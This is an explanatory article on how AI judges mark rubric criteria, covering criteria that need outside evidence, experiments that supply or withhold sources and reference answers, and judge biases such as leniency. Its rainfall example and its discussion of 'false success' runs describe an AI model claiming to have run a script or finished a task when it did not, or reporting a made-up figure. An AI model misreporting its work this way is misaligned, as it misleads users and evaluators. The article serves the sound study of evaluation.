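# Rubric criteria that an AI judge cannot check from the response alone

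## What a judge sees and what some criteria ask about

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking a piece of work. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays and exam answers consistently. Developers of language models adopted them for tasks whose results no simple program can check, such as medical advice, research reports and financial models. Each criterion describes one thing a good response does or avoids. It is usually marked only "met" or "not met", and many criteria are weighted by importance. Experts cannot read every response a model produces, so developers use a second language model, the judge, to do the marking. The lists can be very long. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, count 48,562 physician-written yes-or-no criteria in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

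Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source program that does the marking one criterion at a time. It sends the judge a separate request for each criterion, so that a good impression on one point does not colour the next, and receives a verdict with a short explanation. Then it adds up the weights. If w is a criterion's weight, and v is 1 for a met criterion and 0 for an unmet one, a rubric without penalties gives

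score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and last scores 0.7. Each criterion carries the same weight whether the judge bases its verdict on evidence or guesses, and nobody can tell from the total which verdicts were guesses. Developers use these totals to compare models and as rewards in training.

The judge often receives very little with each request. The judge prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has slots for the user's prompt, the response and a single criterion, and allows only a 1 or a 0 with a reason. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which supplies the task, one criterion and the answer, and requires a PASS or FAIL. It also instructs the judge to go by the actual answer and not by claims of compliance. That is sensible for a criterion about the answer's content, but hard to follow when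 the criterion concerns something the model did elsewhere. Neither prompt has a slot for source documents, logs or test results, or lets the judge say that the criterion cannot be assessed on the evidence given, though Rao and Callison-Burch's program does offer that verdict.

### The verdict as a function

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, put this arrangement into a formula:

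ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item being evaluated, C is the context that comes with it, J is the judge model, and ŷ is the verdict. The context may include the rubric, a few marked examples, part of a log, or a reference answer, which is a known correct answer used for comparison. Evidence that is in neither x nor C can affect the verdict only through what J learned in training.

You et al. call this a closed-world limit and distinguish two forms of it. The missing evidence may be the state of some system, such as the contents of a file, a database record or the result of running a program. It may also be a fact outside the judge's knowledge, such as whether a dosage agrees with current prescribing information. A judge with wider knowledge might well be able to check the dosage, but no amount of general training would reveal whether a particular script crashed on a particular machine this morning.

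### Five kinds of criterion

In an invented example, a user gives a model a file of rainfall records and asks for a script that averages them. The model writes the script, explains it, and reports, "I ran it; the mean is 812 mm, close to the published 809 mm." The rubric for this task has five criteria.

| Criterion | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The method is explained clearly | Readable from the text | The response |
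| (b) The published figure is right | Fact about the world | The publication that gives the figure |
| (c) The script runs | Result of execution | Running the script on the data |
| (d) The model ran it before reporting | Claimed action | The record of what the model did |
| (e) The units follow the system prompt | Instruction the judge may not have been shown | The system prompt |

Two judges can still disagree about what "clearly" means in criterion (a), but the response contains all the evidence they need. The other four criteria need outside evidence, which here means anything that is necessary to settle a criterion and is not in the response.

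A judge can partly check criterion (c) from the response. One that reads code well will notice a missing bracket or a misspelt function, and can fail the script with confidence. Passing it with confidence is harder, because the script may also depend on a column name in the data file or a library version, and the response may not show either.

Either of (c) and (d) can be true without the other. The script may run perfectly even though the model never ran it and made up the 812, or the model may have run it, had it crash, and reported a plausible number anyway. Criterion (b) is independent of both, since a model that ran nothing may still quote the published figure correctly.

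Criterion (e) is slightly unusual because the evidence is text that somebody already has, namely the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. If the system prompt requires inches, an answer in millimetres fails, even if millimetres look natural to the judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) note in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that standard judge templates have no place for the system prompt or for the policy that the model was supposed to follow. Copying the system prompt into the judge's context would let the judge check (e) by comparing two texts.

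The survey by Chen and colleagues classifies criteria differently, by the standard they rest on: the task's own requirements, the model's observed behaviour, or outside knowledge and professional norms. This is useful for someone writing a rubric, but it does not separate the criteria a judge can check from those it cannot. Criterion (e), for example, would be grouped under task requirements with easily checked criteria such as "the answer has three paragraphs".

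Two criteria on the same subject can also be of different kinds. In its guidance for rubric writers, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) rejects the criterion that a response names any winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, but accepts it once it lists the three winners. C then contains the fact, and the judge only has to match names. Similarly, "gives the published figure as 809 mm" is readable from the text, provided the criterion's writer looked the figure up correctly. The five kinds therefore describe a criterion together with the information available to the judge.

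Whether a judge can check a criterion also depends on what counts as "the response". *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks in which a model produces spreadsheets, slides and documents, and sorts them by the main check each one needs. The judge has to recompute a derived figure from its inputs for 21.2% of the criteria, compare a number with the brief or the source data for 16.2%, and trace a value between two places in the files for 9.2%. A judge could check few of these from the model's closing message alone and many with the files open, though some would still require the source data.

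### How common such criteria are

The closest thing to a count of these criteria comes from RIFT, a catalogue of rubric failures by researchers at Snorkel AI. One entry is "ungrounded" verification, where a criterion requires a factual check but the rubric supplies no answer, source or procedure for it. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, illustrate it with a task to compute the totals of 30 invoices and a rubric that awards ten points if "Totals are correct". The wording is clear, but the grader has no correct totals to compare with the response.

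Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied the catalogue to HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations with 1,135 physician-written criteria. Their main detection model, GPT-5.4, flagged 23.3% of the criteria as ungrounded, and at least three of five models flagged 20.6%. Roughly a fifth of the criteria in a carefully made medical benchmark may therefore have this defect.

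That figure is uncertain because language models did the flagging, without human labels to check them, and they agreed poorly on which criteria were at fault. On a sample from a second benchmark, on mental health, two models flagged 12.3% and 13.3% of criteria as ungrounded, but only 3.5% were flagged by both. A test by Aich and colleagues adds to the doubt. They took 60 expert rubrics, had a model rewrite half the criteria in each to make them ungrounded, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect from a list of eight or answer "none". It chose the right label in none of the 60 cases, though it scored 56.7% over the whole test, which also covered the other seven defects and intact rubrics. Because it could choose only one label, it may have detected a problem but picked a similar defect, and it did overuse "misaligned". Even so, developers cannot assume that a judge will identify a criterion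 it cannot check.

The label also depends only on the rubric's wording. A judge with the right source document can easily check many "ungrounded" criteria, and a precisely worded criterion such as (e) could go unlabeled even though the judge lacks the system prompt. The rate is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

### Transcript and outcome

Criteria (c) and (d) concern agents, which are language models that use tools step by step to do things such as search, edit files or send messages. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes between the transcript and the outcome of an agent's attempt, either of which an evaluator might examine. The transcript is the complete record of the attempt, including messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by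 saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A run is a false success when the agent declares the task done but the outcome shows that it isn't. Some researchers build text detectors that identify false successes from the transcript alone. They often report the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

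In the rainfall case, the transcript settles (d) almost completely, because a run leaves a tool call and its output. The transcript is also good evidence for (c), unless the model edited the script after the last run, in which case the record describes an earlier version. The final response omits the call and the output. Its only evidence of a run is the sentence "I ran it", which a model can write without running the script.

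Anthropic's example of a customer-service test uses a different kind of check for each question. A language model with a rubric decides whether the agent showed empathy for a frustrated customer. One program searches the tool-call record for the identity check and the refund request, and another checks the database to see whether the refund went through. Other designers let the judge gather evidence itself, giving it tools to search, run code or query a system before it rules.

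### The information limit

Kumar and colleagues describe a real case in which a judge missed an error when it saw only the answer. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The researchers showed the answer alone to a judge three times, and each time it found no error. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the answer.

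Their argument from this case compares two possible worlds. In one, the passages do not mention cost and the answer is correct; in the other, they give a price and the answer is wrong. A blind judge, without the material the response had to respect, receives the same words in both worlds, so any fixed verdict is wrong in one of them. An informed judge, the same model with that material, can tell the two worlds apart. The general principle, known in information theory as the data-processing inequality, is that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

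Some arithmetic shows how this limit can hide behind a respectable score. Suppose a judge must rule on 100 responses like the rainfall report, each with a published figure. Suppose 70 of the figures are right and 30 are wrong, the judge does not know any of them, and nothing in the text gives a clue. If the judge passes every figure, it is correct 70 times, for an accuracy of 70%. It has also caught none of the 30 errors. Every one of them is a false positive, here a "met" verdict on a criterion that is not met. (Studies of error detection, Kumar and colleagues' among them, often use the term the other way round, for correct text that a judge wrongly flags.)

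Balanced accuracy exposes the problem. It is the average of the judge's accuracy on the good items and its accuracy on the bad ones, in this case the average of 100% and 0%, or 0.5, which is chance. No other way of guessing does better. Without a clue, the judge passes right and wrong figures at the same rate, p, and so

accuracy = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

balanced accuracy = ½[p + (1 − p)] = 0.5

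The second line stays at 50% for every p. The first rises with p and peaks at 70% when the judge passes everything. A developer who chooses among uninformed judges by plain accuracy will therefore pick the most lenient one.

Real rubrics have similar proportions. In the banking data of Dücker and colleagues, 66.3% of the criteria are met, so a judge that always answers "met" would be right 66.3% of the time without finding any failures. They therefore report F1 on the unmet criteria, which combines the share of unmet criteria the judge finds with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are correct. The always-"met" judge scores zero on this measure. But a judge that always answers "unmet" would score 0.504 on the same data, and 0.747 on a second set where most criteria are unmet. Any such score therefore has to be compared with what a judge could get without reading the responses.

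### What a judge knows, and what wording gives away

The calculation assumed that the judge knew none of the figures and that the text held no clue. In practice either assumption can fail.

A judge may already know the fact. If it reliably remembers 40 of the 100 figures, with the same share of right and wrong ones, and passes the rest, it catches 12 of the 30 errors, raising accuracy to 82% and balanced accuracy to 0.7. This helps most with well-known facts and hardly at all with obscure ones, such as the average rainfall of a small town. Kumar and colleagues describe the judge's knowledge as a second channel of information that is partial and unreliable. A judge that misremembers will fail correct answers just as confidently.

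The other assumption fails when wording correlates with truth. Suppose the writing model hedges ("roughly", "I believe") on half of its wrong figures and a fifth of its right ones. A judge that fails every hedged figure, without checking any of them, catches 15 errors and wrongly fails 14 correct figures. Its balanced accuracy is 0.65, well above chance, although its accuracy has barely moved, to 71%. But only 15 of the 29 figures it failed, about half, were wrong.

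Both effects seem to appear in an experiment that Kumar and colleagues ran on HaluEval, a collection of questions with correct and false answers. When they removed the question from a judge that already lacked the supporting documents, its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, though they had expected it to fall. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers as wrong when it saw the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. They think the question prompted the judge to form its own belief about the answer and then mark down answers that conflicted with it. The judge's success without the question suggests that an answer's wording gave some indication of whether it was correct. The two prompts also differed in phrasing, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

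Even when a judge cannot verify a criterion from a response, the text may still contain evidence about whether the criterion is met. Nothing in a single response establishes whether 809 mm is the published figure, but across many responses, style, hedging or plausibility may correlate with correctness. Even a weak correlation can let the judge do better than chance, and its score then depends on how the writing model expresses itself when it is wrong. If the model stopped hedging, the judge would lose that signal, even though the model's figures would be no more accurate.

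The location of the evidence still measurably affects how much the source helps a judge find errors. Before scoring their results, Kumar and colleagues coded 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence for each lies outside the text. They then compared the share of errors that a judge found with and without the source. On average, adding the source lowered that share by 10 percentage points for categories with all the evidence in the text and raised it by 21 points for those with all of it outside. The correlation across categories was 0.65 but fell to 0.58 without two sets of translations, so they call the relationship fragile.

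## Experiments that withhold or supply the source and the correct answer

The argument from two possible worlds shows that a judge without the source must sometimes be wrong. Kumar and colleagues measured the size of this loss and how much of it a more capable judge could recover from its own knowledge. They used seven public datasets whose makers had already established which outputs were right. On six of them, the same judge examined the same outputs with and without the source, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The seventh, a set of arithmetic problems, was used only in a separate experiment in which a model revised its answers on a judge's advice. When the judge gave that advice blind, the answers got worse on two of the three datasets tried.

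The source is the article for a news summary, the original sentence for a translation, and the instruction for an instruction-following task. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The central comparison also used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose list price is 10 to 17 times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

All three authors work at Hosho, an evaluation company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They wrote 37 predictions before the runs that would test them and divided the predictions into 83 clauses, each with a numerical threshold. Of the 81 clauses they tested, 32 met the threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the successes were plain contrasts, such as informed judges doing better than blind ones, while predictions of effect size calculated from information theory mostly failed. The records are in a private repository without an outside timestamp,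 so readers cannot confirm when the researchers wrote them.

### The source against a stronger judge

The answer about adding a second floor to a house comes from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that assistants wrote from retrieved passages. Human annotators marked it as contradicting its source. A blind judge had little reason to object, because the answer was fluent and declined to guess, which is good behaviour when the information really is missing.

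To measure how much the passages help, the researchers asked each judge to quote the wrong text in 250 RAGTruth answers with marked errors and 50 without. They used F1 to score the character overlap between the quotations and the annotators' marks. Opus, the most capable of the three judges, scored 0.217 without the passages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.336 with them. The difference of 0.119 has an interval of 0.092 to 0.153, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

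Opus scored 0.476 when it had the passages. On this dataset, replacing Gemini with the more capable Opus raised the judge's score by 0.14 with the passages but by only 0.02 without them.

A second test does not require matching quotations to errors. It uses LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven collections of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. On 1,100 of these claims, the three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The document helped in all eleven collections. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that similar scores from three judges do not establish a ceiling on accuracy without the document, and a judge that knew more of the underlying facts might do better.

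The blind judges in the RAGTruth test saw only the answer, whereas a rubric judge normally sees the user's prompt as well. Adding the question changed each judge's F1 by less than 0.02, with increases for two judges and a decrease for the third. A judge cannot tell from a question about building costs, for example, what the retrieved passages contain.

The blind judges also raised more false alarms. They flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that had no errors, while informed judges flagged 25–57%. These prompts asked the judge to find defects, and a judge that cannot tell where the defects are may report them everywhere.

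When a blind judge flags much of an answer, it is hard to count the errors it actually found. In a larger run on 400 answers with 562 marked errors, a small language model decided whether each of the judge's complaints identified a marked error. By that count, the judge found 366 errors blind and 514 informed. Another method gave credit whenever the judge's quotation overlapped the marked text, and it credited the blind judge with 95% of the errors and the informed judge with 92%. But a judge that quotes most of an answer will overlap nearly every error in it, even if it identifies none of them. No person checked the small model's matching, though a second language model agreed with 92% of its decisions in a sample of blind reports and 96% in a sample of informed ones. The F1 and LLM-AggreFact results are therefore better evidence than the count of errors found.

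Kumar and colleagues gave the blind judge a contradiction detector, which compared the answer's statements with each other. False alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of errors found also fell, from 65% to 30%. Most of these answers were internally consistent but wrong about the passages. The house answer is like this, since nothing else in it conflicts with its statement that the passages give no price.

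The closest test of criterion (e), the one about units in a system prompt, used IFEval, a dataset of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The blind judge received a list of the kinds of requirement that might apply, but not the instruction itself, and found 38% of the violations, compared with 78% when it had the instruction. Both figures missed the researchers' predictions.

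Supplying the source helped only slightly in some tests and made the judge miss more errors in others. On HaluEval's dialogues it raised balanced accuracy from 0.614 to 0.639, and on the same dataset's long-document summaries from 0.689 to 0.700. The second result suggests that a judge may fail to use evidence it has been given when the document is long. For translations from English, adding the original lowered the share of errors the judge found by 7 percentage points in German and 11 in Russian. The researchers suspect that the original drew the judge's attention to differences in meaning and away from other faults.

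### Which material helped, and how much of it

A judge might improve merely because it has more text to work with. To test this, the researchers replaced each RAGTruth source with one from another item of the same task and similar length. The judge then made 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the correct source. It also found 76% of the marked errors, compared with 61% with no source, even though the wrong source held no information about those errors. The most likely explanation is that the judge flagged more text and some flags landed on errors by chance. Measuring only the share of errors found would therefore have made the wrong source look like an improvement.

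Irrelevant text did much less damage when the judge also had the right source. Hiding the source among ten unrelated documents lowered the judge's recall (the share of real errors it finds) from 92% to 87%. The judge also did nearly as well with only a small part of the source. For each claim in an answer, the researchers picked the three closest source sentences, which together made up 11% of the source. With only these sentences, recall was 90.8%, compared with 92.7% with the whole source.

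With the shorter version, false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which failed the researchers' own criterion of no increase. Perhaps the sentences that supported some correct statements were left out of the selection. Somebody also needs the full source to make the selection, so the shorter version reduces how much the judge reads but doesn't remove the need to obtain the document.

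It was more useful to number the source sentences and require the judge to cite one for every defect. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88, and recall fell by only half a percentage point. But asking the judge to restate the source in its own words before ruling lowered balanced accuracy on HaluEval's summaries from 0.700 to 0.665, although a separate check found most of the restatements faithful.

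In an experiment directly relevant to rubrics, Kumar and colleagues varied the statement of requirements and the source separately. On 166 RAGTruth answers, a clear list of requirements removed an average of 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer. The source accounted for the entire gain in errors found. When the judge had no source, stating the requirements lowered its recall by about 11 percentage points. Better wording can stop a judge from flagging things that do not matter, but the judge still cannot check a figure against a document it has never seen. Kumar and colleagues separated the two effects this way after their original prediction had failed, and from a single run, so the exact share credited to each is less reliable than the general finding that they differ.

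### Correct answers from experts

Many criteria have no source document to attach. A finance question, for example, may call for an accounting rule and some arithmetic, and a response to it could be checked against the correct answer. In *No Free Labels* (2025, revised April 2026), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested how much having that answer as a reference helps a judge.

The researchers began with questions that each have one defensible answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 of these with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each question and solution together. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for that test, and the researchers corrected 15 of the 40 answers that were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

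Six language models answered the questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response as "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", and an error in any step made the whole response incorrect. The graders were unanimous on 54% of the responses. The researchers dropped the 14% on which the graders reached no consensus or agreed that they were not sure. Five of the six models then served as judges. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what random verdicts would give.

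The researchers also split the results by whether the judge itself had answered the question correctly. The table gives κ for three judges, each marking one response at a time.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
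| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer. Writing out its own answer first hardly helped GPT-4o on these questions, since that answer was wrong. With the expert's reference, agreement rose sharply for every judge. Some groups are small (the 0.81 for GPT-4o has a margin of ±0.13), but the same pattern holds for the other two judges and under a second wording of the prompt.

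This explains how a weak judge could beat a strong one. Over all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with the expert's references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so nearly a third of the references it wrote for them were wrong, and comparing a correct response with a wrong reference tends to produce a wrong verdict. Qwen answered fewer than half of the finance questions correctly, but with a sound reference it only had to compare two solutions, which is much easier than solving the problem.

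The human labeling process somewhat inflates this result. The graders used the same references that the judges later received, and were told to grade as if the reference were right even when they found a mistake in it. If a reference was wrong, a judge given the expert's reference could therefore agree with the graders while both were mistaken. The experts had checked the references in several rounds, which makes this less likely, but κ here still measures agreement with graders who used those references rather than measuring correctness directly.

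Another comparison suggests that shared wording is not the main reason for the gain. Krumdick and colleagues gave the five judges GPT-4o's own answers as references, using only questions where people had confirmed that those answers were correct. Agreement was 0.61 with these references, 0.69 with the experts' references and 0.46 with no reference, and the margins of error for the first two overlap. A developer might therefore have a model draft the references and pay experts only to check them.

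Subtly wrong references lowered agreement to 0.21, far below the level with no reference. Most of the drop came from correct responses that the judges marked wrong because they differed from the reference. In some cases, though, a judge identified the mistake in the reference and graded the response correctly. References taken from other questions did no measurable harm, with agreement at 0.50. This differs from the result with wrong documents in RAGTruth, perhaps because an answer about leases is easy to recognize as unrelated to a question about bonds, while another document of the same type may pass for the right one.

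All the judges in this study are old. Newer models can answer more of these questions themselves, so there should be fewer questions on which a reference matters most. But a developer still needs the correct answers to find out which of the remaining questions a judge gets wrong.

### One right answer or many

Kumar and colleagues also tested the effect of supplying a reference, which made performance worse in this case. They used FRANK, a dataset of news summaries in which people have labelled each sentence as accurate or not. Each article also comes with a summary written by a person. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 632 sentences, with and without the article and the human summary in each combination. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were actually wrong.

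| What the judge saw beside the summary | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| The article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| The human summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Both | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the whole article raised its precision by 0.195, but adding the human summary erased 0.160 (82%) of that gain. With both texts, the judge found slightly more of the errors than with the article alone, 93% against 84%, but raised more than twice as many false alarms. Two repetitions with fresh verdicts gave nearly the same results for both arms that used the human summary.

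In an invented example, an article reports that a council has approved a bridge that will cost £4 million and take two years to build. The human summary mentions the approval and the cost, while the summary under review mentions the approval and the two years. Both are accurate, but a judge that compares them without checking the article finds no support for "two years" in the human summary and flags it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that judges do this because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant line in a long article, though they did not test that explanation.

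The apparent conflict with the finance study comes from a difference in the number of acceptable answers. The finance experts wrote their questions so that any correct response would agree with the reference, which made disagreement good evidence of a mistake. Good summaries differ in what they include, so disagreement with one of them is very weak evidence of a mistake.

A further experiment by Kumar's group supports this reading. On 500 HaluEval questions, each with a single correct answer, the same judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 when given only the question and the response. Its accuracy was 0.852 when it also had the supporting text, and 0.919 when it had the correct answer instead. Adding the correct answer to the supporting text raised the score by 0.051, whereas providing a reference along with the article in the news test had lowered it by 0.151. Some of the reference's advantage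 is trivial, since a correct response often repeats it almost word for word and the judge need only match the wording. The share of false answers caught is a fairer measure, and the judge caught 88% with the reference and 85% with the text. The group ran this test after its planned ones, and each side of the comparison with the news test rests on one dataset and one judge.

How useful a reference answer is for checking a rubric criterion depends on how many ways there are to meet that criterion, which may differ from the number of ways to do the task. There are many ways to write a good summary of the bridge article, but only one figure meets the criterion "gives the cost as £4 million". In the rainfall example, a reference figure of 809 mm would be enough to check criterion (b), but a model script would be a poor guide to criterion (c), because a very different script may run just as well.

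### Matching a reference instead of deriving the answer

When an agent calls a tool, it has to fill in arguments such as a date, a city or an account number. Each argument usually has one right value, so a reference should help. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what judges do when the right value is not plainly shown to them.

In one case, an agent is renting a car. An earlier search returned 8,560 characters of results, and the ID of the correct vehicle begins at character 2,946. The judge sees only the first 1,000 characters of each result, a cutoff that resembles common practice in deployed agents, so it never sees the ID. When the agent then uses the correct ID to request details for that vehicle, all four judges in the example reject the request.

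A correct value may also be missing from the visible conversation because the tool's description supplies a default that the user never mentioned, or because the agent had to infer the value. To compare these cases, the researchers adjusted each judge to accept 80% of all correct values. They then calculated what they call the derivation gap, which is the judge's acceptance rate for correct values visible in the conversation minus its rate for a given kind of correct value. If a judge accepted 95% of the visible values and 40% of those cut from its input, the gap would be 55 points.

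The seven judges tested were five ordinary language models and two scoring models that return only a probability. On ComplexFuncBench, a set of multi-step tasks with long tool results, the gap for values removed by the cut was between 56 and 81 points. A developer may not notice this form of the blind-judge problem, because the judge receives the tool results and lacks only the part it needs.

The gap for defaults is harder to explain by missing evidence. FC-RewardBench contains single requests short enough to show in full, and the judge's prompt includes each default. For example, a user might ask for a picture without mentioning quality, and the tool's description sets quality to "high". The seven judges still accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct visible values. The base rates don't justify this gap, since 77% of the proposed defaults in the data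 were right, compared with 75% of the visible values.

On a third benchmark, which used financial queries, the gaps were 23 to 32 points for values with no traceable source. The judges' caution may have been partly reasonable here, because only 45% of these values were correct.

Ma and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether judges that cannot see the correct value are uncertain or misled. In 257 cases, they moved the correct value from the user's request into a list of eight saved items and put a wrong value of the same kind at the top. When the correct item was second on the list, four judges ranked correct values above wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.92 and 1.00. When it was last, and cut off from the judges' view, AUROC fell to between 0.40 and 0.49. When correct values were compared only with the visible wrong value, AUROC was between 0.27 and 0.40. Judges that were merely uncertain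 would have scored near 0.5, so these judges preferred the wrong value they could see.

The researchers gave three of the four judges the complete history, and those judges recovered to at least 0.98. For the ordinary benchmark cases, the complete history also narrowed the gap on values that the cut had removed, but it did not improve any judge's ranking of values that had to be inferred. Defaults were in view from the start, and repeating the default in an extra line changed acceptance by at most about 6 points. Notes that gave the expected value and explained why it applied raised acceptance to between 73% and 88% for the 142 correct defaults they supported.

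The judges followed these notes even when the notes were wrong. On the first two benchmarks, where the wrong values were mistakes models had actually made, the researchers replaced the correct value in each note with one of those mistakes and changed nothing else. Acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and acceptance of wrong ones rose by 20 to 58. The wrong values in the financial data were made by mechanical edits, such as shifting a year, and the judges resisted them better.

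In a related test, the researchers took 59 wrong values and added excerpts from the history that contained the same value in another role. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted 2. This matters for anyone who retrieves evidence for a judge, because it is easy to find text that repeats a claim but has no bearing on whether the claim is right in its place. Qwen3.8-27B's result suggests that some judges can tell the difference, but the study included no leading commercial models, so it does not show how common that ability is.

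As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose having a second model work out the answer. This model reads the complete history and writes down the expected value and source of each argument. The judge receives that note with its usual shortened input. Adding the note improved AUROC for all four judges on all three benchmarks, by 0.01 to 0.22. AUROC was also higher than when the judge received the complete history, by an average of 0.12 on ComplexFuncBench and 0.04 on the financial data. When two of the judges wrote their own reference from the shortened input, they gained at most 0.03. That fits the finance study, where GPT-4o's own answers were of little use on questions it could not solve.

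The risk of error now lies with the second model, because a judge that follows its notes will also follow its mistakes. When an argument has two acceptable values, the problem with the news summaries returns, and the judge may reject the value that the note leaves out. The researchers hid the proposed value from the second model while it worked. When they let the model see that value, it named the wrong value as the expected one up to six times as often.

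## Experiments on what sways a judge that cannot check

Ma and colleagues' judges preferred a wrong value they could see to a correct one they could not see. A judge that lacks evidence may rely on something else, and what it relies on affects which way it errs. In the rainfall example, a judge that cannot look up the published figure might pass "809 mm" because it recalls that number, perhaps wrongly. It might also find no error and treat the criterion as met. Or the wording might persuade it, for instance if the response calls the figure "well established" and cites a yearbook.

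The verdict is the same in all these cases, so telling them apart takes further data.

| Behaviour | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from prior knowledge | Ask the judge the question without showing it the response | Its verdicts follow its own answer, even when that answer is wrong |
| Assuming the criterion is met | Show it plainly worded right and wrong claims about which it knows nothing | It passes most of both |
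| Taking wording as proof | Show it the same claim in different styles | Its verdict changes with the style |

Experiments usually include only one of these tests, so many results fit more than one explanation.

### Guessing from prior knowledge

A judge can mark a response by working out its own answer and seeing whether the two agree. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) treats this as the only route open to a judge without a reference or other evidence, and builds a simple model of it. Suppose a question has k possible answers, the judge answers correctly with probability c, and its mistakes fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong answers. Then

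probability of passing a right response = c

probability of passing a wrong response = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

With four options and c = 0.7, the judge passes 70% of right responses and 10% of wrong ones. With c = 0.25, which is no better than picking at random, it passes 25% of each, and its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

For an open question, k is very large, so the judge's own mistake will hardly ever match the response's, and under these assumptions a judge that doesn't know the answer would reject almost everything. If a judge instead passes most wrong answers, either it isn't comparing them with an answer of its own, or it shares the responding model's mistakes. Shared mistakes are quite possible, because models that learned from similar text may have the same misconceptions, but assuming that mistakes are evenly spread rules them out.

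Krumdick and colleagues' finance results fit the basic prediction, since unaided judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. A judge that is competent in the subject can manage without a reference. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Gemini marked answers to structured physics questions without being given a solution, and its marks had a rank correlation of 0.845 with human marks.

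Researchers can also make a judge's beliefs conflict with its evidence. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaces the correct reference with a wrong entity and tests candidate answers that match either the original or the replacement. The judge is supposed to mark against the reference, so if it passes the original answer, it has relied on its own knowledge instead. Scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. In the physics experiment, by contrast, judges given a deliberately false solution awarded some correct answers almost no marks. Judges may rely more on their memory of a name than on their own solution to a physics problem, but neither experiment tests that explanation.

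### Assuming the criterion is met

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured what they call agreeableness bias, a tendency to accept valid and invalid work alike. Fourteen language models wrote feedback to help high-school students fix 366 incorrect Python programs the students had written. The same 14 models then served as validators, labelling each piece of feedback valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, counting a piece as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that was not in the program.

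Most validators recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Every validator missed the same 26% to 29% of the invalid items (the paper gives both figures), and only 2% were caught by all 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least likely to accept feedback. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any validator.

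Plain accuracy hides most of this leniency because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The leniency also makes models look more alike than they are. If 90% of one model's feedback is valid and 80% of another's, a validator that accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones would mark 93.9% and 91.8% as valid. The ten-point difference would shrink to about two.

Adding more validators helped little, because they missed many of the same errors. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and a rule that let any four validators reject an item caught 30.9%. The researchers had more success estimating each validator's error rates from human labels and correcting the totals. With labels for five models, they could predict the sixth model's share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points. This correction makes a model's overall score more accurate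 but does not identify which verdicts are wrong.

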